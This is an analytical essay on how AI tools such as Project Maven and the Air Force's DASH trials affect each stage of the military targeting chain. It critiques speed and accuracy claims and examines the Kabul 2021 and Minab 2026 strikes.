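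To build a detector of this kind, people first mark and label the objects in many images. A single model might need 10,000 images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book. Engineers then adjust the model until its labels mostly match the human ones. When a new image arrives, the model scores how much each part resembles, say, a truck, and the software draws a box around any part that scores above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software catches more of the real trucks but also boxes more rocks and sheds. People can then check the boxes, which is much quicker than watching everything.

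The first detectors went to special operations troops in Somalia at the end of 2017. They found the software useless and disconnected it. With help from a contractor, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed.

### What NGA says it has saved

NGA has run the imagery side of Project Maven since 2022. Its program, NGA Maven, is separate from Palantir's Maven Smart System, although users often work with both. In March 2026 Markham told Congress that, according to combatant commands, NGA Maven had cut the time to detect an object of interest "by as much as 80 percent in some cases".

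This is the most direct official claim about exploitation, but it's fairly weak. "As much as" and "in some cases" mean that 80 percent is the best result, and the typical one could be far lower. The commands that reported it were the program's own users. Markham didn't say how many minutes the work originally took, how many trials there were, or when timing started and stopped.

Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, the whole chain would shorten by much less. In the earlier example, exploitation would take 6 minutes instead of 30. If nothing else changed, the chain would take 96 minutes instead of 120, a reduction of 20 percent.

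A second 80 percent figure, easily confused with the first, comes from Whitworth's 2025 speech. He said that the time lag of NGA Maven's models had improved by 80 percent in a year, referring to inference, the computing a model does when someone gives it an image. If that used to take ten seconds and now takes two, the analyst gets the boxes eight seconds sooner but needs as long as before to look at them. Whitworth introduced the figure by saying that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. That is surely right, but faster inference does not by itself make a model better at telling them apart.

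Markham also said that automated tools now do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. If that means 30 percent of the hours, and the rest takes people as long as before, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4 times. An 80 percent cut in time would be a fivefold speedup. The two figures are consistent because the first describes basic work in general and the second describes the best cases of a single task. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what analysts gain on an ordinary day.

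Something similar may explain the anonymous NGA official's claim of a tenfold and then a fivefold gain in speed. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing a published extract from Manson's book, reports what appear to be the underlying numbers. NGA officials said the United States went from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with language models. If both claims describe the same gain, "faster" meant more targets per day, and the time spent on each target may not have changed.

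The 5,000 is probably the number of targets that the system could process if there were enough targets, people and weapons. Hvylya describes it as the number that American forces hit, but that can't be right for the war in Iran, where even the first day's total was far below 5,000.

### How often the detector is right

Early reports of Maven's accuracy seem to contradict each other. A week into the first combat trials, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus, summarizing Manson, writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

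Both could be true, because "accuracy" can refer to two different things. Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the detector puts boxes around 80 of them and around 100 bushes and shadows. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is only 44 percent, because 100 of its 180 boxes are wrong. A buyer who hears only the recall will be pleased, but a soldier who has to check every box may well stop using the detector.

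The best-known comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarizes the report. This measure sounds closer to recall, and it's hard to say how useful the system was without knowing the number of false alarms. The analysts were clearly better, but they still missed about one object in six.

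Success rates also vary widely from place to place, which an average doesn't show. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where the background behind people was thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Images from Ukraine included snow and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off. This is a serious weakness because the next war may well be somewhere the developers have few pictures of.

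Retraining can help a lot. Manson told Bateman that in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, US staff collected more satellite images and asked technology companies to improve the models overnight. They used the long column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv as training material, and the models began to find things. NGA has since tried to make retraining easier. Whitworth described a portable system that lets troops train a model for a particular need in hours or days instead of months. They would still need good, correctly labeled images of the new place.

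All these accuracy figures are old for this technology, so 60 percent is not a reliable guide to how a model performs in 2026. Official statements since then include little newer data on accuracy. By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models against its own reliability standards, but Whitworth didn't say what score they had to reach. Markham's 2026 testimony gives the number of active users (more than 30,000) and the time saved, but no accuracy figure.

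A newer result comes from a harder task. The Navy and others have tried to put recognition software on the drones themselves, which leaves less room for large computers and for help from an analyst. In the summer of 2025, developers showed General Caine that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, according to Bateman and Manson. Manson said that this kind of automatic recognition had not been successful on the drones, partly because it was difficult to install the software on so many different models. A destroyer at sea is also fairly easy to see because it is large and surrounded only by water, while a launcher beside a wood has trees, sheds and other trucks around it.

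### How false alarms use up the time saved

A detector saves time only if checking its detections takes less time than searching without it. Say there are N images, and an analyst needs s minutes to search each one. The software flags F of them, and each flag takes c minutes to check. Then

time saved = N × s − F × c

The detector stops saving time once the share of images it flags, F/N, reaches s/c. If a check takes three times as long as an ordinary search, that happens when the detector flags a third of the images.

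Here is an example with 1,000 images, ten of which show a launcher. Searching an image takes one minute, and checking a flagged one takes three because the analyst has to zoom in and compare it with older pictures. The shares of launchers found are loosely based on the historical figures above, and the numbers of false alarms are invented. In this example, the analyst judges every flag correctly.

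| | Analyst alone | Detector in familiar terrain | Detector in new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, out of 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 | 297 |
| Images to check | – | 57 | 300 |
| Minutes of work | 1,000 | 171 | 900 |

In familiar terrain the detector saves almost 14 hours but misses one launcher, which many commanders would consider a good trade. In new terrain it saves 100 minutes and misses seven launchers out of ten. The software runs just as fast in both, so a claim based on its computing time would not show this difference.

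Launchers are also rare, so most flags are false alarms. Even in familiar terrain, only 7 of the 57 flagged images show a launcher, and the other 50 come from the 990 images without one. An analyst who has rejected 20 flags in a row may look less carefully at the next, which the table doesn't account for. Any false alarm the analyst misses is passed to the people who have to confirm what the object is before anyone may attack it.

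Better sensors also produce more data to check. NGA's director, Bredenkamp (2026), states in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that the amount of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. With three times as many images and the same detector, the 171 minutes of checking would become 513. Satellites that return every 15 minutes would shorten the wait for an image but also produce many more images to read.

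NGA already gets millions of detections a day, and Whitworth said that it uses AI to help sift through them. It probably has to, because checking one million detections at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or a full working day for almost 350 people. This second round of software decides which detections a person sees, so its errors matter as much as the detector's, and testing the detector alone would not reveal them.

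### Points of interest for Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows what faster analysis of collected data can produce. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the US military's European Command set up a targeting cell with people from the 18th Airborne Corps. The corps's commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, said the war "became our laboratory". According to the Kyiv Independent, data came in from sources including satellites and Russian soldiers' Instagram accounts, and there was far more of it than people could have sorted unaided.

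By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called points of interest. Each gave the time, the elevation and a slightly imprecise location of something that Ukraine might want to strike. The Americans avoided the word "target" because they didn't want to look like a party to the war. According to Kraus, with Maven's help they passed along 70 points on some days, or about one every 20 minutes, and 267 on the record day, or about one every five and a half minutes.

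These numbers are impressive for a cell whose models had struggled with snow a few months earlier, and they are good evidence that software can help people get through a mass of images and produce a steady flow of leads. It is less clear how much of the flow came from the software, because the Americans were also gathering more satellite pictures and a large invading army gave them plenty to find.

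The figure of 267 measures throughput, and only for the first part of the chain. Manson told Bateman that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting to send a weapon at it. This is a claim about latency in the best cases. Such speed also depended on Ukraine having a weapon ready. The points became much easier to use once the United States had supplied HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher that fires GPS-guided missiles.

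The 267 were points of interest, not successful strikes. The Ukrainians still had to work out exactly where each object was, decide whether to attack it and find something to attack it with. A burned-out tank would also have counted toward the 267 if a model had mistaken it for a working one.

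## Tracking and identifying the target

Before staff may attack an object that a detector has found, they need positive identification (PID). For most targets, this means establishing what the object is, whose it is, what people are using it for now, and whether it is still the same object that staff examined earlier. A correct label from the detector is not enough, because the detector can correctly label a burned-out tank that nobody has a reason to strike.

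Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), whether an object is a lawful target depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time". The United States never ratified the protocol but applies much the same test. If an army moves out of a barracks and a school moves in, the building normally stops being a lawful target, even if it looks the same from above. An identification can therefore become outdated even if the target's file hasn't changed.

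### What an image can settle

A classifier is the part of a detector that attaches a label, such as "truck" or "tank". The label helps more with some targets than with others.

| Question | Tank in open country | House in a city | What a classifier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | The shape usually shows it | Plainly a house | A lot for the tank, almost nothing for the house |
| Whose is it? | Its type, markings and position often show this | Staff need records, intercepted calls or informants | Perhaps the type of tank |
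| What are people using it for now? | Fighting, unless it is wrecked or abandoned | A home, a command post or both | Visible clues, such as an antenna or a playground |
| Is it still the same one? | It may have moved | It stays put, but the people in it change | Matching of old and new images |

One good image of a tank in open country may give staff most of what they need to identify it within a minute, but the label may not show which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so staff also need to know where each side's units are. Software can quickly help with this by showing friendly positions on the same map.

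Correctly labeling a building as a house is nearly useless, because staff need to know who is inside and what they are doing. A language model may save an analyst an hour of reading by finding and summarizing every report that mentions the address, but only if someone has already collected evidence about the house.

A person is even harder to identify as a lawful target. Forces may generally attack a man in ordinary clothes only if he belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in the fighting, and an overhead image rarely shows either. An object in his hands might be a rifle or a shovel. Even if a classifier correctly identifies a rifle, he may still be a civilian, since many civilians own rifles.

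### Waiting for something to happen

Some of the evidence doesn't exist when staff start looking, so they have to watch a place until its routine becomes clear. The military calls this developing a pattern of life.

Suppose staff think that fighters are using a house and want to know whether a family lives there too. A child crosses the courtyard once every two hours on average, at random moments. (The numbers are invented.) The chance of at least one crossing in t hours is

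1 − e^(−t/2)

If a child living in a house comes outside at random, on average once every two hours, the chance of seeing the child is 15 percent in 20 minutes of watching, 63 percent in two hours and 95 percent in six. An analyst who sees no child in the first 20 minutes has therefore learned very little about whether one lives there, and faster computers don't shorten the wait. Five more drones don't help much, since they record the same 20 minutes from other angles. Real families are less regular than this calculation assumes. They sleep, and they stay indoors when they hear aircraft, so a whole night of video might show nobody.

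Software can still help in two ways. It can mark every moving person for the watchers, who miss things when they stare at a screen. If they notice only half the crossings, their chance of spotting a child in six hours drops from 95 to 78 percent, and marking could recover some of that loss. Software could also search old recordings. If a drone filmed the house all last week for some other reason, searching the video might take minutes. The filming still took a week, but that week passed before the targeting process began. Such footage is far more likely to exist for a deliberate target than for a dynamic one.

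### Holding on to a moving target

The missile launcher won't stay where staff identified it. Following it by hand means steering a camera and never looking away.

Automatic tracking usually works in a loop. The software finds the launcher in one frame of video, estimates its speed and direction, predicts where it will be in the next frame and looks for a matching object near that spot. It then corrects the estimate and repeats, many times a second. If the launcher passes under some trees, the software keeps predicting for a while and looks for it on the far side. This frees the operator to study the rest of the scene or supervise several tracks.

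Tracking saves time mainly by preventing restarts, a saving that average step times don't include. In the invented 120-minute chain used earlier, 45 minutes remained after identification, and software cut that to 31. Suppose a crew tracking by hand has a 1 percent chance of losing the launcher each minute. Its chance of keeping track of the launcher is 64 percent over 45 minutes (0.99^45) and 73 percent over 31 minutes. If automatic tracking cuts the risk to 0.2 percent a minute, the chance over 31 minutes rises to 94 percent. Every loss adds at least another 15-minute identification and perhaps a new search, so good tracking can save more time than a faster image reader.

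Trackers also make mistakes that are easy to miss. If the launcher and a similar truck drive into an underpass together, the software may follow the wrong one out. The track on the screen looks unbroken, but the earlier identification is now attached to the wrong vehicle. Losing the target would be safer, because staff would know they had to identify it again. Such swaps are much more likely in city traffic than on an empty road, which is a good reason for a person to check again just before the attack.

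### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla through Kabul for eight hours without losing it. The military then destroyed the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The official accounts mention no AI targeting system, so the case shows that people can misidentify a target even after watching it for hours.

In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie, then its commander, described the command's own investigation of the strike. Three days before the strike, a bombing at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. In the 36 hours before the strike, the strike team and leaders at the airport received more than 60 reports of further threats, some of them contradictory. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones were watching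 a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. and two men got out and received a bag.

The team followed the car from stop to stop, and in the afternoon it saw men load what it took to be explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometers from the airport, and at 4:53 a missile hit it. The chain took two minutes if measured from the car's last stop but eight hours if measured from the first sighting, and most of those eight hours went into identification.

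The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that one of his stops was the organization's office, which the team failed to recognize, and that the "explosives" were containers of water for his home, where the supply was erratic. Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan. The team tracked the same vehicle all day but was wrong about what its driver was doing.

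McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike", but said at the same briefing that his forces had had no time to develop a pattern of life. These statements can both be true, because the team followed the car for eight hours but saw only one day of Ahmadi's routine. A week of watching might have shown him repeatedly carrying water home. The team acted on "reasonable certainty", a lower standard than the "near certainty" that many other US strikes required.

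The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led a second official review from outside the strike team's chain of command. He found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike that killed* (2021). The full review is classified. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports Said's point that he had weeks to study the data, while the team had only hours. The team was therefore short of time both to question what it had recorded and to record more.

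Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, can make a team much more confident the longer it watches, even when the evidence is weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that a white Corolla at the compound belongs to an attacker. The team then sees three suspicious things, each 1.8 times as likely if the driver is an attacker as if he is innocent. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 1.8 three times gives a probability of about 6 percent. A biased team that treats each sighting as five times as likely for an attacker gets 56 percent from the same video. After five such sightings, the correct probability is 16 percent, but the biased team's estimate is 97 percent.

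Said recommended red-teaming, which means assigning someone to argue against the team's reading. That takes extra minutes, but the delay would have been worthwhile in Kabul. Faster technology might have helped too. The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed in real time, CBS News reported. A program that marks people in video might have detected the child, though the figures were partly hidden. CIA analysts elsewhere reportedly saw signs of children, but their warning didn't reach the operators in time. Better links between the two teams could have sped up that warning. None of these tools would have shown what was in the containers.

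### Minab, February 2026

The failure in Minab, a town in southern Iran, involved a stationary target, and there had been years to find out what the building was. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported a higher toll.

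There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible, though it has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Munitions experts found missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to operate in this war, according to Just Security. Israel denied any role, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By March 11, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault.

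The Pentagon had still not published its full report by mid-October. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. Advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most details of the inquiry therefore come from anonymous officials. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in its own published report that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The White House dismissed the UN body behind that report, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

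#### How the record went out of date

The accounts largely agree on the original error. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the military's main database still classified it as part of the compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer field and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system not connected to the main database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

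NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. This is hard to explain, because images that old would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. Either the age is approximate, or the images showed the building and nobody recognized it as a school.

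Staff had at least two more chances to catch the mistake. People normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). But reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the file. The targeting systems also carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Senior commanders approved some strikes despite these warnings. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) reports that two people familiar with the decisions told CNN the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Nobody from the Pentagon's much-reduced civilian-harm staff reviewed the site.

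#### Whether AI played a part

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably an ordinary human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, also blamed the people who built the target lists. They said that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets and that this compound had probably been on a list for years.

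Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

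The March accounts mainly explain where the error came from, while the later one helps explain why nobody caught it, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, so their version probably deserves more weight. But they were anonymous, and military officials may want to share the blame with a contractor, just as Palantir has reason to deny responsibility. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned, mistook the school for something else in an image, or chose to attack it without human approval.

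The software seems likely to have carried the old error forward. According to Bloomberg, the site went into Maven with its wrong classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes, where in past conflicts it had taken staff hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the top-priority targets. A slower process would have given people more chances to look at a recent image and question the soccer field. We can't know whether anyone would have done so, since people working at an ordinary pace had left the entry uncorrected for about nine years.

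#### What a fresh check would cost

Rechecking a target need not take long. If an analyst needs an hour per target (a guess) to compare the latest image with older ones and search public sources for the address, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 people. A headquarters that has planned a campaign for months has time for this if it doesn't leave the checks to the final days. An hour would often be too long when the target is a launcher that is about to drive away.

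Software could do part of the job. Computer vision can compare images taken years apart and flag a new wall, although Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anybody had asked for such a comparison at Minab. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is a promising use of fast software, but there are no public figures on how many errors the function misses or false alarms it raises. A person would still have to find out what a new wall means. At Minab that might have taken a few minutes, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

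An inspector could ask for the date of the newest image in every target file and the date when somebody last confirmed what people were using the place for. Software can easily record both dates and hold back any file whose confirmation is too old. Commanders would have to set the age limit and decide whether anyone may override it when they are in a hurry.

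## Passing on the target and choosing a weapon

Once staff have identified the missile launcher, they have to choose a weapon and send the launcher's location to someone who can fire that weapon. In the invented 120-minute chain used earlier, these two jobs took 15 minutes, and software cut that to one minute. Armed forces claim savings at least as large for this part of the chain, and here the claims are often believable. Much of the time is spent copying information from one computer to another, so an army can save that time by connecting the computers, even if people still make all the judgments.

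### Grid references in notebooks

The 1st Brigade Combat Team of the 82nd Airborne Division, a US Army paratroop unit, deployed for the 2026 campaign against Iran. A soldier from the brigade, writing in War on the Rocks, describes how it originally passed on a target:

1. A drone filmed a possible target while a junior paratrooper, with less than a year's experience of this work, watched the video.
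2. The paratrooper copied the target's grid reference (its position on a military map) into a notebook.
3. The paratrooper read the reference out to a command post, where soldiers passed it on by voice to the next one.
4. After several command posts, the request reached a unit that could fire.

Every handoff took time and gave someone a chance to mishear a digit. If soldiers make an uncaught mistake in 1 of every 100 handoffs (an invented rate), a reference passed on four times will be wrong about 4 percent of the time.

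The brigade tried a partial remedy that needed no new software, "quick-fire" channels on which soldiers called the firing unit directly instead of going through intermediate command posts. This shortened the chain, but because all the calls now arrived in one place, the soldiers there had more requests to process and the network became more congested.

The brigade also spent about 3,500 hours trying to connect its drones, cloud services, targeting software and fire direction systems (the computers that work out how to aim the guns). That is about 20 months of full-time work for one person. Different organizations had built the systems for different purposes, so the soldiers had to set up special links, find out why they failed and test them again.

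A working link can still deliver bad data. Suppose one program reports a target's height in feet and the next expects meters. A launcher 300 feet above sea level then appears on the second screen at 300 meters, more than three times too high. (This example is made up, but the brigade did have trouble translating data between systems.)

Drone video and target data reached a secure cloud, but soldiers still had to check and correct the data, then send it to the fire direction systems by hand. The soldier judged this "too slow for combat operations in Central Command", meaning the Middle East. The manual transfer caused the delay, but the account gives no times, so it's unclear how slow the process was or how much faster it had become.

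The brigade also had access to Maven Smart System and connected some, but not most, of its sensors to it. The brigade had no engineers on site, and even a minor change to where data went took weeks of coordination, sometimes with offices in the Pentagon. Such changes need approval because a new link between two systems can let in a hacker or corrupt the data that a gun crew relies on.

This is one brigade's experience, and the soldier who describes it wants brigade commanders to have more money and authority. But the account is specific and doesn't flatter the brigade, so it's probably a better guide to how a unit passes on targets in the field than a demonstration with the manufacturer's engineers present.

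### From 743 minutes to under one

One of the largest claims about speed comes from Scarlet Dragon, the Maven exercises of the 18th Airborne Corps, which includes the 82nd Airborne Division.

The public source is an August 2024 conference talk by Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander. According to MeriTalk (2024), he said that a "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, in the first exercise in December 2020, and that the corps could do one in under a minute by the time of the talk. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, which also covers the talk, reports that in the first exercise an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open in commercial satellite images. The system then passed its location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank.

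Neither report says when timing began and ended. Cogbill described the early exercises as taking in data, using AI to identify potential targets, and passing those targets digitally to a shooter. If the 743 minutes cover all three steps, some of the saving comes from exploitation, but if they cover only the last step, it comes almost entirely from better links.

The starting figure is also suspiciously high. A soldier can read a grid reference over a radio in well under a minute, so even a long line of command posts shouldn't need 12 hours. The 743 minutes come from the corps's first attempt to connect systems that nobody had designed to work together, and Cogbill called the early exercises "a pickup game". The figure reflects the difficulty of setting up that connection and is a poor measure of how long the Army normally took to pass on a target before it had Maven. Cogbill had joined the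 corps only two months before the talk, so he was presumably repeating a figure from its records.

An earlier claim from the same exercises is much smaller. In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, said decision-making that might have taken as long as five hours now took one, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That is a fivefold speedup, while Cogbill's figures imply one of more than 700 times. The two men were probably timing different things, and the technology had three more years to improve before Cogbill spoke. O'Callaghan's figure is probably the better starting point for estimating how much faster the whole process became, though "as long as" suggests he chose a slow case for comparison.

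O'Callaghan was speaking about an exercise earlier that month, when the corps used satellite images to search for simulated targets across four eastern states. C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021) reports that nearly 20 platforms and units from the other services took part. In Nextgov's *One Army corps sees data education as the foundation of AI-enabled targeting* (2021), an officer from the corps said that AI was helping with some of the slowest parts of the kill chain. The officer's example was spotting a target in commercial satellite images and getting the detection to units on land, at sea or in the air. Only the spotting needs a program that can recognize a tank; to pass on the detection, the units' computers have to accept the message.

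Probasco also attributes much of Maven's value to access and connections. Without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy way to get satellite images and had to collect data, ask for permission and match weapons to targets by hand. She says building the system was perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one. The developers worked in 90-day cycles tied to the exercises, so soldiers could find a broken link in one exercise and test the repair in the next. Dozens of such repairs may well account for most of the fall from 743 minutes to one.

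So the corps can very likely pass on a target within a minute when everything is connected and its engineers are close by. In 2026, more than five years after the first Scarlet Dragon, a brigade from one of its divisions went to war without that ability. A time recorded in an exercise shows what a headquarters can do, but the units below it may not gain the same ability for years.

### From the observer to the gun

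The 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii has come closer to a fully digital chain. The Department of War's *25th Infantry Division Leads Push for Faster, Data-Driven Capabilities* (2026) describes how the division tested a new command system in February 2026, during the exercise Lightning Surge 2. A soldier at an observation post picked out a simulated target and entered it on a digital device. The target appeared on a shared map at the command post, where leaders checked and approved it with a few clicks. The mission then went straight to the crew of a howitzer, a kind of artillery gun.

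No one had to retype a grid reference or read it aloud at any point, steps the 82nd's brigade had been unable to eliminate. But the division had help from dozens of companies and several Army program offices, and its soldiers were in training. They had also just put new radios and a private 5G network on the guns and launchers. The Department of War says that the digital chain "greatly reduced time", but gives no times from before or after. The exercise therefore shows that such a chain is possible, but not how much time it saves.

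According to the U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*, an "AI mission system" streamlined the targeting data from different sensors. A newer program, the Artillery Execution Suite, then took in the data so that soldiers could quickly calculate how to fire.

Computers have calculated how to fire artillery for decades. The Army's existing program for planning and directing artillery fire entered service in 1995, Breaking Defense (2025) reports. Colonel Charlie Brown, an artillery commander in another division, said the program had worked well for two decades, mostly in static campaigns against insurgents, but he doubted it could keep up in a faster war. The Army is now trying to get data into the guns' computers faster.

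Connecting systems becomes harder as their number grows. If every one of n systems needs a direct link to every other, engineers have to build

n(n − 1) / 2

links. Ten systems need 45. If each system connects to a shared data layer instead, ten links are enough, and an eleventh system adds one more. Major General Luke Cropsey runs the office that oversees roughly 50 Air Force programs for command and communications, which would need up to 1,225 direct links. (Many pairs never need to exchange anything, so the real number would be lower.) He told a conference panel in 2025 that incompatible data formats were among his toughest problems and that this work "is not glamorous at all", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

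### Six thousand ways to strike twenty targets

Weapon matching leaves more room for machine judgment. To hit the launcher, an officer may need a bomb on one aircraft, a different weapon on a second, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them. Project Convergence showed that a program can propose a single gun within seconds. The US Air Force has since tested harder versions of the problem in a series of trials called DASH.

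Its second trial, DASH 2, took place in Las Vegas in July 2025. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to write software that matches weapons to targets, a step the Air Force calls "match effectors". The users were air battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft during a fight. The developers first watched them do the job unaided, then tested the tools in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers and changing the software as they went. For each new target, a tool gave the battle manager a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. At the end, the Air Force compared people working alone with people using the tools.

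The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and two of them each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Estimates of the speedup vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trials, put it at sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, from the same program, said people needed about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. From his numbers, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference.

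| Measure | People | Software | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund's figure | not given | not given | 16 |
| Time to produce one set of options | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 |
| Options per minute | 0.19 | 75 | 400 |

The second row measures latency and the third throughput, so both can be right. Ohlund's figure is harder to explain. It would fit if he included the time people took to use the tool, since 16 minutes divided by 16 is one minute, but this is a guess. A participant gave another baseline, telling DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about ten minutes.

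The figure of 400 is the least useful, because an officer needs one good option for each target. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and reading the options for a single launcher would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. A battle manager would look only at the top few, so most of the others add little and the quality of the ranking matters a great deal.

Some of the options were wrong. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An officer in a hurry could easily miss that mistake, because the weapon and the aircraft both exist and the plan looks sensible. Only about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent, but nobody had yet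 retested the tool.

The Air Force also reported that the software made errors about as often as people did. This sounds more favorable than Claude's account, but both can be true if people also made many mistakes. Two weeks is very little time to write such a program, so matching human accuracy was a good result.

### Nineteen minutes against one

The next trial, DASH 3, began in September 2025 with a wider task. Teams had to produce whole courses of action, meaning a sequence of moves and the aircraft, weapons and support needed for each. The problems included airstrikes, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a Navy ship that had lost power. Battle managers came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

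Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes to make their plans, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid.

Ohlund described the tools as "up to 90 percent faster", but going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95 percent. A 90 percent cut would leave almost two minutes. The difference matters little in practice, and he may have been rounding, or the 19 minutes and the 90 percent may come from different sets of problems.

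Ohlund described the limits of the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately put people under pressure and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real data are classified, everyone worked with unclassified approximations on unfamiliar systems. Before the trial, the people and the AI tools received about 20 pages of documents, including tables of how likely each missile was to defeat each target. People forgot some of this under stress, while the best tools kept all of it.

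The 48 percent score is therefore probably a low estimate of how experienced planners perform on familiar work. Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that the group also included people with senior experience, so it isn't a score for beginners. The conditions were harsh, but officers in a large war would also face unfamiliar problems under stress.

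The trial's one-minute figure doesn't include the work that the company behind the best tool did in advance. The company went through the documents, put all the data into one format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something its software could use. The 82nd's brigade spent thousands of hours on a related problem and still had data that needed correcting, so a real unit might not be able to give a planning tool such clean data.

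The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The higher score in DASH 3 is therefore poor evidence that the tools can now avoid mistakes like sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

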